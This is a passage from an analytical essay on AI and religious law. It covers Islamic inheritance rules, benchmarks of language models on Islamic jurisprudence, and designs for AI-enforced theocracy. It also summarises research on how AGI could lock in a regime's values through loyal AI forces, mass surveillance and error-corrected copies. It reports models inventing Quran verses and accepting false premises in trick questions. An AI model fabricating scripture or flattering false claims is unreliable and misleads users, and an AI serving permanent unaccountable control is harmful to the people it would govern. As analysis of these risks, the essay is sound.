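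1/2 + 2/3 = 3/6 + 4/6 = 7/6

No verse explains what to do when the shares add up to more than the estate. The four main Sunni schools use a method called *'awl*, which reduces every share in proportion. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 12,500 inheritance problems, illustrates it with shares that add up to 8/6. For the husband and sisters, the jurist keeps the ratio of three to four but divides the estate into seven parts instead of six. The husband gets 3/7 and the sisters share 4/7.

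Twelver Shia law rejects *'awl*. It protects the husband's half and makes the sisters bear the whole shortfall, so they share the other half. Iran's civil code follows this rule. If the woman left $42,000, the results would be:

| | Share in the Quran | Sunni division | Twelver Shia division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1/2 ($21,000) | 3/7 ($18,000) | 1/2 ($21,000) |
| Two sisters together | 2/3 ($28,000) | 4/7 ($24,000) | 1/2 ($21,000) |
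| Total | 7/6 ($49,000) | 1 ($42,000) | 1 ($42,000) |

Sunni tradition credits *'awl* to Umar, the second caliph, who found no reason in the verses to prefer one heir to another and so reduced all their shares in proportion. Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet, disagreed. He pointed out that a husband still has a fixed share when his wife leaves children, though it drops from a half to a quarter, while sisters who have a brother lose their fixed share and divide whatever remains with him. Ibn Abbas inferred that God had given the husband's claim priority. Shia jurists reason in much the same way.

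Both arguments are respectable and start from the same verses. A computer can calculate either division, but it can't learn from the Quran which one to use.

Sunni jurists also disagree with each other. In one worked example from Bouchekif and colleagues, a person dies leaving two brothers, five sisters, a paternal grandfather and four great-granddaughters in the male line. Their solution follows the majority opinion and gives two thirds to the great-granddaughters, a sixth to the grandfather and the remaining sixth to the brothers and sisters. But Abu Hanifa, who founded the school that the Taliban's judges follow, held that a grandfather excludes brothers and sisters just as a father would. On his view, the grandfather gets a third and the brothers and sisters get nothing.

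### How well language models know the law

Researchers have tested language models on these rules and on Islamic law more widely. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), a team at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar gave seven models 1,000 inheritance questions, each with six possible answers. In *MAWARITH*, many of the same researchers dropped the multiple choice and asked six models to name the heirs, assign the shares and adjust them.

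Two tests cover more than inheritance. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) has 718 questions based on 38 legal texts from seven schools, including Twelver Shia law. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on the Quran, hadith and Sunni fiqh.

| Test | Models | Best score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* | 7 | 93.4% (o3) | 42.9% (ALLaM 7B) |
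| *MAWARITH*, by Bouchekif and colleagues | 6 | 90.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 32.8% (Fanar-C-2-27B) |
| *IslamicLegalBench*, by Elmahjub and colleagues | 9 | 67.7% (GPT-5) | 31.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| *IslamicMMLU*, by Abdelaal and colleagues | 26 | 93.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 39.8% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |

Models that specialise in Arabic did not do especially well. ALLaM, which Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority developed, answered 58 percent of the easier inheritance questions correctly but only 28 percent of the harder ones. ALLaM and Fanar, a Qatari model, were both much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

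The best models are more accurate on the text of scripture than on Islamic law. In Abdelaal and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.3 percent on the Quran, where it had to identify the chapter a verse came from or pick out a verse by its number, and 89.1 percent on fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence).

Weaker models sometimes invented scripture. Llama 3 supported a wrong answer with a nonexistent verse about women being owed "a quarter of what they earned". Models also included relatives who had no right to inherit, such as the brothers and uncles of a man who left a son. Others misread Arabic family terms and counted one kind of heir as two.

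Some errors came from reading only part of a verse. In one case, a man left his parents and four half-sisters on his mother's side. Verse 4:11 gives the mother a third, but reduces her share to a sixth if the dead man had siblings. Some models applied only the first part and gave her a third. Under the majority view, the correct share is a sixth, because the half-sisters reduce the mother's share even though they inherit nothing themselves.

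*MAWARITH* counts a share as correct if it is within 0.1 of the right figure, with the whole estate counted as 1. The Sunni and Shia divisions between the husband and two sisters differ by only about 0.07. If the tolerance works as the paper defines it, a model could use the wrong school's method and still get full marks for the final division.

*IslamicLegalBench* shows a more worrying pattern for any state that wanted to enforce religious law by machine. GPT-5 correctly explained the reason behind a ruling about 80 percent of the time, but no model scored above 56 percent on questions about the exact conditions of a contract or similar act, which courts need to know. One question included the false claim that Abu Hanifa required eight conditions for a sale with advance payment. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight.

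Elmahjub and colleagues asked 51 trick questions of this kind. The two best models each accepted the false claim in four of them, and the worst accepted it in 44. No model declined to answer more than 4 percent of the time, although even the most accurate got about a third of the answers wrong or incomplete. Another AI model, o3, did most of the grading, but two experts in Islamic law who checked a sample of 140 answers largely agreed with its grades.

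Engineers can remove many of these errors. AlDahoul (2025), in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, had three models vote and reached 92.7 percent accuracy. Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026), in *CVPD at QIAS 2026*, won an international contest on inheritance problems with a small model that had scored 0.35 out of 1 by itself on practice cases. They wrote a program that applies the inheritance rules, used it to solve about 100,000 invented cases, and had the model consult the most similar ones before answering. This system scored 0.935 on the final test.

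Most of that improvement came from rules people had written down in advance. Swaileh and colleagues point out that these rules vary between schools and national legal codes, so engineers have to choose a version explicitly. Their program does not cover all the main Sunni schools.

The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests and would probably make fewer mistakes of memory and arithmetic. But a more capable model still can't settle a question on which qualified jurists disagree. *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven fields of classical scholarship, found that legitimate disagreement also makes open-ended answers hard to grade unless the question specifies which answer is expected.

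Abdelaal and colleagues tested this difficulty with 800 questions that simply asked for the ruling on a topic and offered four answers, each correct in a different Sunni school. A model with no preference would choose each school about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash came close to that. The paper reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 had a preference that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 models. But it also reports that GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 percent of the time, which should have remained significant too if the model answered all 800 questions, so the individual figures need some caution.

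A model whose answers were spread evenly across the schools of Islamic law would be useless in court, even if the spread looked fair. A judge who relied on it might apply Hanafi law in one case and Maliki law in the next without realizing.

### What clerics let AI do

Religious bodies have started to use AI, but so far they have left the final decision to human scholars. Qom, the centre of Iran's clerical establishment, held its first AI conference in 2020, according to The Independent's *Iranian officials mulling over use of AI to issue fatwas*. Clerics there hoped AI would help them analyse texts in more depth and respond to the public faster. AsiaNews' *Iran* reports that Mohammad Ghotbi, who heads a technology group in the city, said robots would not replace senior jurists but could be "a trusted assistant". Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, wanted Iran to be among the world's top ten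 countries in AI.

Iranian academics have expressed similar views. Mohammadian (2026) urges jurists to use AI to model legal scenarios and work on new medical questions. Alikhani, Malekmohammadi and Gholami (2026) found that seminary media describe AI as a tool whose effects depend on the people who design and use it.

Saudi Arabia has a "fatwa robot" that answers believers directly. Elmahjub and colleagues report that it uses only fatwas that scholars have already approved and connects the user to a living scholar when those fatwas don't cover a question. Other authorities are stricter. Nahdlatul Ulama, a large Indonesian Muslim organisation, forbids chatbots from issuing fatwas, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet whatever AI produces on religious matters.

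These limits leave AI with searching, drafting and matching questions to existing answers. This still gives it a good deal of influence, because a believer's question seldom fits an old fatwa exactly and the system has to select the closest one. The people who maintain the collection of fatwas have more influence than the system. In 2016, a Saudi robot of this kind would have told women not to drive. By 2018, its operators would have had to replace the fatwas behind that answer, and users might never have noticed.

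The scholars also have an obvious interest in the principle that only scholars may issue fatwas, which a ruler may not share. If he found his clerics slow or disobedient, he could dismiss them and let the software decide. Hibatullah is unlikely to be the first ruler to do this, since he has forbidden his own officials to use smartphones.

### Four designs

A government that handed decisions to an AI could base it on scripture alone, on scripture and one legal school's rules, on a particular jurist's views, or on the orders of whoever holds office. A case that no scripture covers helps to compare these options.

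Suppose a man dies leaving a widow, a brother and a frozen embryo. A year later the widow has the embryo implanted and gives birth to a son. If the son counts as an heir, the widow gets an eighth of the estate, the son gets the rest and the brother gets nothing. If he does not count, the widow gets a quarter and the brother gets three quarters. Classical jurists had rules for a child already in the womb when his father died, but not for a frozen embryo.

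**Scripture alone.** This design leaves open everything that jurists had to add, including what the husband and two sisters should receive. The model would fill the gaps with what it had learned from other texts in training, so the engineers who assembled those texts would unintentionally settle points of law. If the government upgraded to a newer model, the sisters' share might change even though the Quran had not. The model would probably give a confident answer about the embryo, but another model might confidently give the opposite one. The government could tell the model not to answer where scripture gives no rule, but most of the law would then be missing.

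Encoding **scripture and one school's rules** is much more workable. The school's rules settle the case of the husband and sisters, and programmers can write them as ordinary code and check the results. They would still have to deal with disagreements within the school and choose which date's version of the rules to use. A machine built on Hanafi rules in 1900 would have made the wife of a missing man wait until his whole generation had died. Later Hanafi jurists removed that cruelty, but a machine that stored the rule without error for centuries would have preserved it.

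Only someone with permission to edit the code could change this system. Clerics could read the rules and see what had changed, which they can't easily do with a trained model. In the case of the embryo, the system would still have to determine whether a freezer is enough like a womb, and two Hanafi jurists who agree on how to draw analogies can disagree about that. The designers could make it refer such cases to a human scholar, but he would become an authorised interpreter whom later rulers could replace.

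**A model of a particular jurist.** Engineers could train an AI on everything Khomeini wrote and have it answer almost any question as he would, including questions about the embryo. But Khomeini changed his mind, so they would have to choose between his earlier and later views. In 1988 he corrected even Ali Khamenei, his former student, about the limits of the government's power. An AI trained only on his earlier work might well have made the same mistake.

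Nobody could correct the AI system the way Khomeini, when he was alive, corrected Khamenei. Its answer about the embryo would be a guess at what Khomeini would have thought. Whoever selected his writings could also change the law by leaving out one of his letters. The design would also be hard to reconcile with Shia doctrine, because most Twelver jurists hold that a believer may not begin to follow a marja who has already died.

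**An AI that obeys the office-holder.** An intent-aligned AI reliably tries to do what the person or body controlling it wants, so it would not need a theory of how to interpret scripture. It would ask the supreme leader or the king about the embryo case and carry out his answer. He or his successor could change any rule by giving a new order.

Telling an AI to obey a religious officeholder moves the problem of interpretation from scripture to the constitution, because the AI has to know who holds the office. An AI told to obey Iran's supreme leader, for example, would have to judge which of the written messages issued in Mojtaba Khamenei's name came from him. If the Assembly of Experts dismissed him as unqualified and he rejected its decision, the AI would have to choose between them. Its designers would need to give it rules for such disputes, and those rules would also need interpreting.

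This design fixes who decides but leaves the decisions open, so it would preserve much of the flexibility that Iran and Saudi Arabia have shown. But any one office-holder could end that flexibility by ordering the AI to apply his school's present rules and ignore all his successors. The AI would carry out that order even if he might have decided differently after more thought.

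## How AI could remove the pressures that have changed religious states

A ruler can order an AI to enforce his school's rules and ignore all his successors, but the order will last only if nobody can overturn it. Soldiers might mutiny, a foreign army might invade, or the engineers might switch the system off. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove nearly all such threats. They think AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

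### The argument for permanence

Their argument has three steps:

1. **Preserving the values.** The founders teach an AGI what they want and discuss a wide range of difficult cases with it. They keep copies in many places, so that no local accident can destroy them all.
2. **Carrying them out.** AGI systems with the same goals do all the work the institution needs to survive, including commanding its forces and producing its energy. It no longer depends on people with ambitions of their own.
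3. **Preventing disruption.** If the institution already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, it can build more loyal AI systems than there are people and have them watch anyone who might become a threat.

An AGI could preserve much more than a text can. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem raised by a new technology, because they recorded too little of their thinking. An AGI that had questioned them at length could at least make a good guess. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

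The second step is the least certain, because nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' perfectly either, since the founders' alternative is to trust many generations of human successors.

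Even a well-made AGI has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns could change its values. To prevent this, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original AGI before important decisions, reset its working systems regularly, or have many copies with different experiences vote. If these measures failed, it could forbid its systems from thinking about philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether.

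Finnveden and colleagues assume that AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. For a worldwide institution, they also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. They do not claim that this is likely, and they accept that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals they could never change. They consider the arguments about preserving values and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that the institution would keep acting on those values, because they cannot identify and rule out every cause of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth without economic growth or new technology. A ruler who already distrusts innovation might not mind giving those up.

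### Five copies and a majority vote

Computers store information as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and radiation or a hardware fault occasionally flips one. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of every bit, compares them once a day, and resets all five to match the majority. The vote gives the wrong answer only if at least three copies flip on the same day. If each copy flips with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong answer that day is:

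10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 10p³

There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, and the other terms hardly matter when p is small. If p is one in a thousand, the vote fails about once in 100 million days.

In *AGI and Lock-In*, a forum thread about the paper, Finnveden calculated how well this method would protect a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. He used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory, which gives a p of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day.

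| Copies of each bit | Daily chance of error per bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | A given bit has a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | 3p² | The petabyte probably contains a million or more errors |
| 5 | 10p³ | There is a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte is intact |

An earthquake could wreck all five copies at once, so Finnveden's scheme keeps five copies at each of five separate sites, using 25 times the original storage. Trammell, another participant, asked whether devoting this much storage to the data would weaken a civilisation that had rivals. Finnveden replied that it would take few resources if the institution protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

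The calculation covers random damage. Majority voting does not protect against someone with permission to edit every copy, or against an AI that reads the correct data and draws a new conclusion from it. Religious communities have long been good at preserving texts, which is the part that error correction handles. Muslims have kept the Quran's text stable for centuries through many written copies and memorization, yet Tunisia and Morocco still drew opposite laws on polygamy from it. AI's main contribution would be to preserve an interpreter as reliably as believers already preserve the text.

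### Four pressures and what AI would do to them

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why past governments have not lasted, and each has affected at least one of the religious states.

**Foreign intervention** ended the first Taliban emirate in 2001. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime by example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat because there would be no foreign countries. AI would not create a world government automatically, so this pressure would disappear only if one power or alliance gained a decisive lead. MacAskill raises another possibility, that new technology could make territory far easier to defend than to conquer. A theocracy could then hold its own land indefinitely without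 ruling other countries.

**Ageing and death** forced Iran to lower the clerical rank it required of its leader in 1989, when Khomeini was dying and had no suitable heir. An AGI does not age, and it might help develop medicine that stops people from ageing too. It isn't clear how much this would matter. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age, presumably because many lose power in other ways.

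**Technological and social change** helped Saudi women win the right to drive, because the monarchy wanted workers and foreign investors. AI could weaken this pressure more than any other. A king whose machines did nearly all the work would not need women's labour, and he might not need investors or tourists either. With capable AI doctors, the Taliban could keep girls out of school without running short of medical staff. Finnveden and colleagues argue that new technologies change values partly by strengthening the groups that adopt them. They doubt that any invention would strengthen a powerless group enough to overthrow a dominant one that had unlimited loyal AI.

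**Internal rebellion**, or the fear of it, led Iran to relax its hijab patrols after the protests of 2022. A rebellion can succeed when soldiers join it or refuse to stop it, but AI forces that shared the regime's goals would do neither. Rebels can defeat loyal forces only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched.

Loyal machines would also weaken the clergy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that monarchies have needed religious beliefs to justify them because people otherwise tend to object to inequality, whereas an AI could share the monarch's goal. In 1979 King Khalid asked his scholars for a fatwa before he sent troops into the Grand Mosque. A king with robot soldiers would not have needed one. He could enforce the old rules or abandon them without relying on the scholars, so automation would not necessarily favour religious values.

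### Surveillance in Iran and Afghanistan so far

Neither country has anything like the AI in this argument, but both use technology to watch their people. The best evidence on Iran comes from the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025), whose investigators required "reasonable grounds to believe" a claim before they adopted it as a finding. They obtained a copy of Nazer, a mobile app for reporting unveiled women in vehicles, which works like this:

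1. A police officer or an approved member of the public enters the vehicle's licence plate, with the place, date and time.
2. The app flags the vehicle online and alerts the police.
3. The registered owner immediately receives a text message, which warns her that the police will impound the vehicle if she ignores it.

In September 2024 the authorities extended the app from private cars to taxis, public transport and ambulances.

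The evidence for other measures varies in strength:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nazer app, Iran | The UN mission has a copy |
| Drones watching for unveiled women in Tehran and southern Iran, April 2024 | A finding of the UN mission |
| Iranian courts sentencing women on the basis of police pictures, late 2024 | A finding of the UN mission |
| Facial recognition at the gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran, April 2024 | Reports that the UN mission repeats but does not adopt as a finding |
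| At least 618 arrests of women under the Noor plan in 2024 | One human rights organisation's count |
| More than 100,000 security cameras in Afghanistan | The Taliban interior ministry's own claim |

The figure of more than 100,000 cameras in Afghanistan appeared in *نصب بیش از صد هزار کمره امنیتی پیشرفته در بخشهای مهم افغانستان* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Afghanistan. It covers the whole country, and the ministry gave no separate figure for Kabul's police network. If it is accurate, there is roughly one camera for every 400 Afghans. In Radio Azadi's *زرګونه امنیتي کمرې د افغانستان له امنیت سره څه مرسته کوي؟*, technology specialists said Afghanistan has no laws or safeguards for the personal data the cameras collect, and security experts said cameras cannot prevent every attack or crime. The ministry presents the cameras as a security measure, and their number alone does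 not show how often officials use them to enforce rules on dress or prayer.

Iran's system has not secured obedience. Nazer automates the warning, but people still have to notice the woman and police still have to take her car. AP reported that women were still openly defying the rules in September 2026. The authorities could identify many of them but feared what would happen if they punished them all. Perfect facial recognition would not remove that fear, although a police force of machines might.

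The state has not given up enforcing the hijab, however. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*, Tehran now has a court for "moral security", and BBC Persian has reported that the morality police are back on the streets.

Watching everyone individually would still be far too expensive. Finnveden and colleagues note that renting eight advanced chips cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and that together these chips could perform at least roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, and watching 90 million Iranians would cost nearly $8 trillion, many times the country's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold each decade. After a hundredfold fall, watching all 90 million would cost about $80 billion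 a year. Finnveden and colleagues also think a dominant institution could manage with much less, since it would mainly have to stop people from building devastating weapons, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

### Long lives, exact copies and fixed beliefs

MacAskill describes three further ways in which values could outlast the people who now hold them.

AI might let rulers live for an extremely long time. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. With the same technology, Iran's leaders could have staffed the Guardian Council with copies of Khomeini, and a successor would never have had a vacancy to fill.

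People might also design the next generation's values. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship that designed its citizens' values this way would have their sincere support, so it would hardly need to watch them. A regime that could pass on its beliefs exactly would not face the decline in religiosity that most Iranians report.

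Finally, people might be able to edit their own beliefs. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to become so certain of his religion's truth that no evidence could change his mind. Others might do the same under social pressure to prove their loyalty.

But certainty that a scripture is God's word does not settle what it requires, so the zealot would also have to commit permanently to one interpreter. MacAskill mentions a preference that would do this, which is to obey a favourite religious teacher and to keep wanting to. A believer with this preference would follow the teacher through any change of doctrine, so only the teacher could still revise the rules.

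A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill suggests that a world government able to secure its power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment might therefore come well before anyone could build a permanent institution. He says he is not confident that any of these developments will happen, but considers them likely enough to plan for.

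### Doubts about permanence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age, but programmers keep altering it and it steadily decays. Individuals change their minds too, as Khomeini did in his last years about the powers of Islamic government. Hanson also doubts that a single AI will suddenly outgrow all its rivals, and he expects any power that dominated Earth to face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

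Hanson's examples are organisations and programs that people kept changing, usually because the world around them changed. His doubts apply less to a regime that could restore the original AI after every change and keep the world around it from changing than to one that wants to keep growing and inventing. The second regime's AI systems would have to keep learning.

Competition may be harder to eliminate than death or disorder. Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about AI's long-term effects, agrees with Hanson about this. Advanced technology could give a government complete control at home, Karnofsky writes in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), but other governments could still attack it. He gives three ways in which such rivalry might end:

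- The first country to develop AI that automates research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead.
- The major powers might divide up the galaxy and promise to leave each other alone.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

In the *AGI and lock in* thread, Finnveden accepts that rivalry among several powers could prevent lock-in. But he thinks the powers might instead agree on a permanent compromise, or each become stable behind strong defences.

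Continued rivalry could also make the future predictable, but in a different way. Karnofsky describes a galaxy full of digital beings that do little except work and compete for resources, because their ambitious and aggressive ancestors outgrew everyone else. Few religious values would survive such competition unchanged. A regime whose AI systems stopped work for prayers or refused to charge interest would be at a disadvantage, though perhaps a small one if the machines were rich enough to afford it.

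Values might also drift through argument. In *AGI and Lock-In*, the forum participant Wei Dai imagines an AI that finds a convincing but mistaken argument for changing how it pursues its goal. If all the institution's systems reason in the same flawed way, a majority of them will vote for the mistake. Finnveden answers that an extremely cautious institution could confine nearly all its AI systems to narrow jobs and let none of them do anything resembling ethics, though he adds that this seems like a bad idea. Dai doubts that anyone could enforce such a ban without also stopping technology, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions.

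A regime that enforced religious law would have particular trouble with such a ban, because jurists have to apply old rules to new cases. An AI judge asked about a frozen embryo, for example, would have to reason by analogy. A long series of reasonable analogies could lead to rulings that the law's founders would have rejected, even if the original rules were stored without error. The regime could avoid this only by refusing to decide new cases or by preventing the inventions that create them.

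The charter might also contain aims that later conflict. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that aims to keep power, obey its people and not interfere with their beliefs. If technology leads the people to want a different government, the institution has to give up at least one of these aims. An AI told to protect the unalterable parts of Iran's constitution forever would need a rule for whether Islamic law or democratic government takes priority.

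Regimes that reject evidence have a more immediate handicap. *Five years under the Taliban* (Meduza, 2026) reports that the Afghan authorities tried to block the internet nationwide, and a government that cuts its own engineers off from the internet is unlikely to build the first AGI. But the Taliban reject technology selectively, and they are proud of their cameras. The article also reports that they appear to be succeeding in their campaign against opium, so hostility to modern science has not stopped them from enforcing a difficult rule across the country.

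The handicap might shrink if such a regime obtained AGI from someone else. An AI could hold accurate beliefs about chemistry and weapons while pursuing a goal it took from a preacher, in which case the preacher's errors would barely affect the AI's engineering. The regime would have more trouble if it insisted that the AI share its false beliefs about the physical world, and those errors would harm it most while it still had rivals to exploit them.

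### What a scripture adds

This whole argument also applies to secular values, and a secular dictator could use the same technology. Finnveden and colleagues' examples of values that AGI could preserve include democratic decisions and a ban on weapons of mass destruction, as well as reverence for a particular religion.

A sacred text might make a ruler more eager to use AI to prevent change. If he believes that God has given the final rules, he has no reason to let his successors look for better ones. In 1907 the drafters of Iran's constitution tried to bind all later generations in this way, though they had no means of enforcing it. But secular people can also have strong reasons to make their values permanent. MacAskill observes that a liberal might think it reckless to risk a fascist takeover, and a fascist might fear liberalism just as much. Religion therefore probably strengthens a wish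 to prevent change that is common to many ideologies.

Some religious doctrines discourage permanent rule by AI. Latter-day Saints expect God to send new instructions through living prophets, so an AI that enforced today's commandments for ever would contradict that belief. Iran's constitution gives the jurist authority only until the hidden Imam returns. An AI built to rule for ever would have to give way to him, and its designers would have to tell it how to recognise him. Other believers may think that God will protect his own law without the help of AI.

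A scripture also gives believers something they already agree on. Finnveden and colleagues think that getting different groups to agree would be a much larger obstacle to lock-in than the cost. Muslims who agree on little else accept the same Quran, whereas a coalition of secular governments would have to negotiate its charter from scratch. A religious coalition could therefore start by promising to protect the text and settle the details later.

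Sunni and Shia governments could both sign a treaty that made the Quran supreme, but they would still disagree about details of the law, such as how to divide the inheritance when a woman dies leaving a husband and two sisters. For an AI to enforce the treaty, one side would have to accept the other's law, or each could keep its own law in its own territory. AI enforcement could make separate laws permanent too, and people in both territories could then no longer change schools of law.

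## Whether a believing ruler would change his mind with an AI's help

An AI that only obeys a ruler will enforce whatever he believes when he gives the order. Some researchers have suggested building AI that serves what a person would want after learning and reflecting more, rather than what he wants now. This approach, called preference idealisation, might catch a religious ruler's mistakes before he made them permanent. But he would have to care more about finding the right answer than about proving that he already had it, and he would have to let the AI act on what he would want after reflection.

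### Fred and the diamond

The best-known version is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so someone who hands him box A has obeyed him without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would wish for if he knew the facts.

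Yudkowsky wanted an AI to estimate the volition of all humanity. It would ask what people would want if four things were true of them:

- **They knew more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **They thought faster.** They notice better ways to get what they want.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would side with that hope.
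- **They had grown up farther together.** The AI would model how people influence each other, and would not treat each person as if he had done his thinking alone.

The AI would act where people's idealised wishes agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Yudkowsky opposed giving an AI a fixed list of commandments because a list omits most of what people care about and its makers rarely plan for being wrong. He thought even a true scripture would need no special treatment. If some holy book really were the source of all goodness, people who knew more would see this and want the AI to follow it.

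But his plan covers everyone on Earth. A ruler who controlled an AI could have it idealise only his own wishes, and other people's objections would not count.

### Advice for al-Qaeda's programmers

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He first answered that the project would probably fail as most careless projects would, and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Quran. He then imagined skilled and cautious programmers who still wanted to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women, but who feared making a mistake that would horrify future Muslim scholars.

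One of these programmers suggests asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building the same thing. Telling him to study the Quran would be useless, because he would refuse or might misread it. They need advice that could rescue someone from errors he cannot see, and the American will accept it only if he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to work out what he would want if he knew more, rather than trust his present self. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims.

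Yudkowsky would give the programmers the same advice and warn them not to check whether humanity ended up Muslim. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and only approve or veto it. But a judge who vetoed every future without his own religion would be choosing the outcome himself.

This argument can persuade only people who already suspect they might be wrong, as Yudkowsky recognises. Few of the rulers in the historical cases showed such doubt. Hibatullah's justice ministry treats objecting to his laws as a crime.

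### Why a confident believer might allow inquiry

A ruler who is sure his scripture is true should expect honest inquiry to confirm it, so he has no reason to forbid an AI to investigate. A ban would suggest that he was less confident than he claimed.

A puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke shows how the ruler might resist this conclusion. Anyone who knows that a claim is true also knows that all evidence against it is misleading, and so seems entitled to ignore such evidence in advance. The philosopher Gilbert Harman answered that new evidence can destroy a person's knowledge, and that the person then has no right to ignore it. But a ruler who refuses to look at the evidence will never reach that point. He may also believe that people lose their faith through temptation or pride, in which case he could trust his own judgment and still want to keep the AI away from his subjects.

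Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, thinks AI will make refusal harder. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-running podcast, he described roughly this process:

1. Groups with opposing views each train an AI to predict events accurately, and examine its inner workings to find out what it treats as true.
2. Their AIs give the same answers, much as scientists of every religion agree about when the dinosaurs lived. People who cannot check the work themselves find this agreement persuasive.
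3. Researchers test which rules of reasoning lead to correct answers on questions where the truth is known. They also check that an AI trying to deceive them cannot do so while following the rules.
4. AIs apply the same rules to harder subjects, including philosophy and ethics.

Shulman expects that no religion, philosophy or political ideology would survive this intact. The last step is the most doubtful, because rules that work well for forecasting might not settle what is good. He replies that moral views often depend on factual claims. People once defended barring women from certain professions by saying that women did not want to enter them, although a ban would then have been unnecessary. Saudi scholars likewise opposed women driving because they expected it to cause harm, and an AI could have tested that prediction.

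Shulman also explains how Iran's clerics might avoid this outcome. If they noticed that some AIs weakened their users' faith while others were designed to strengthen it, they might quickly require the second kind and use it themselves. If they then competed to look loyal, they could all become more extreme than any of them had intended.

AI could also stop reformers from rising. Mikhail Gorbachev reached the top of the Soviet system while privately thinking much of it was terrible. A party that used AI to select for sincere loyalty might never have promoted him.

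Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's understanding of the world. But his process depends on people being free to build rival AIs and compare their answers, and a government that controlled every AI in the country could prevent that.

### A theocratic leader in 2040

Althaus and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that many fanatics want above all to see their beliefs vindicated. When the facts contradict those beliefs, fanatics may try to change the facts. Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently acted partly to make the Torah's predictions come true. A fanatic who became more like the person he wished he were might be more devout and less willing to listen.

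Holden Karnofsky similarly expects some people to want an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it". He said this in an interview that *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes at length.

Althaus and colleagues imagine the leader of a theocratic state obtaining superintelligent AI in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorism abroad. He has also allowed female prisoners to be raped before their execution, to ensure that they go to hell. The outcome depends on the AI's goals.

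**His present wishes.** The AI enforces his reading of scripture immediately.

A set of principles would help if reasonable people chose them, but if the leader chooses them, he will probably pick his own school's doctrine.

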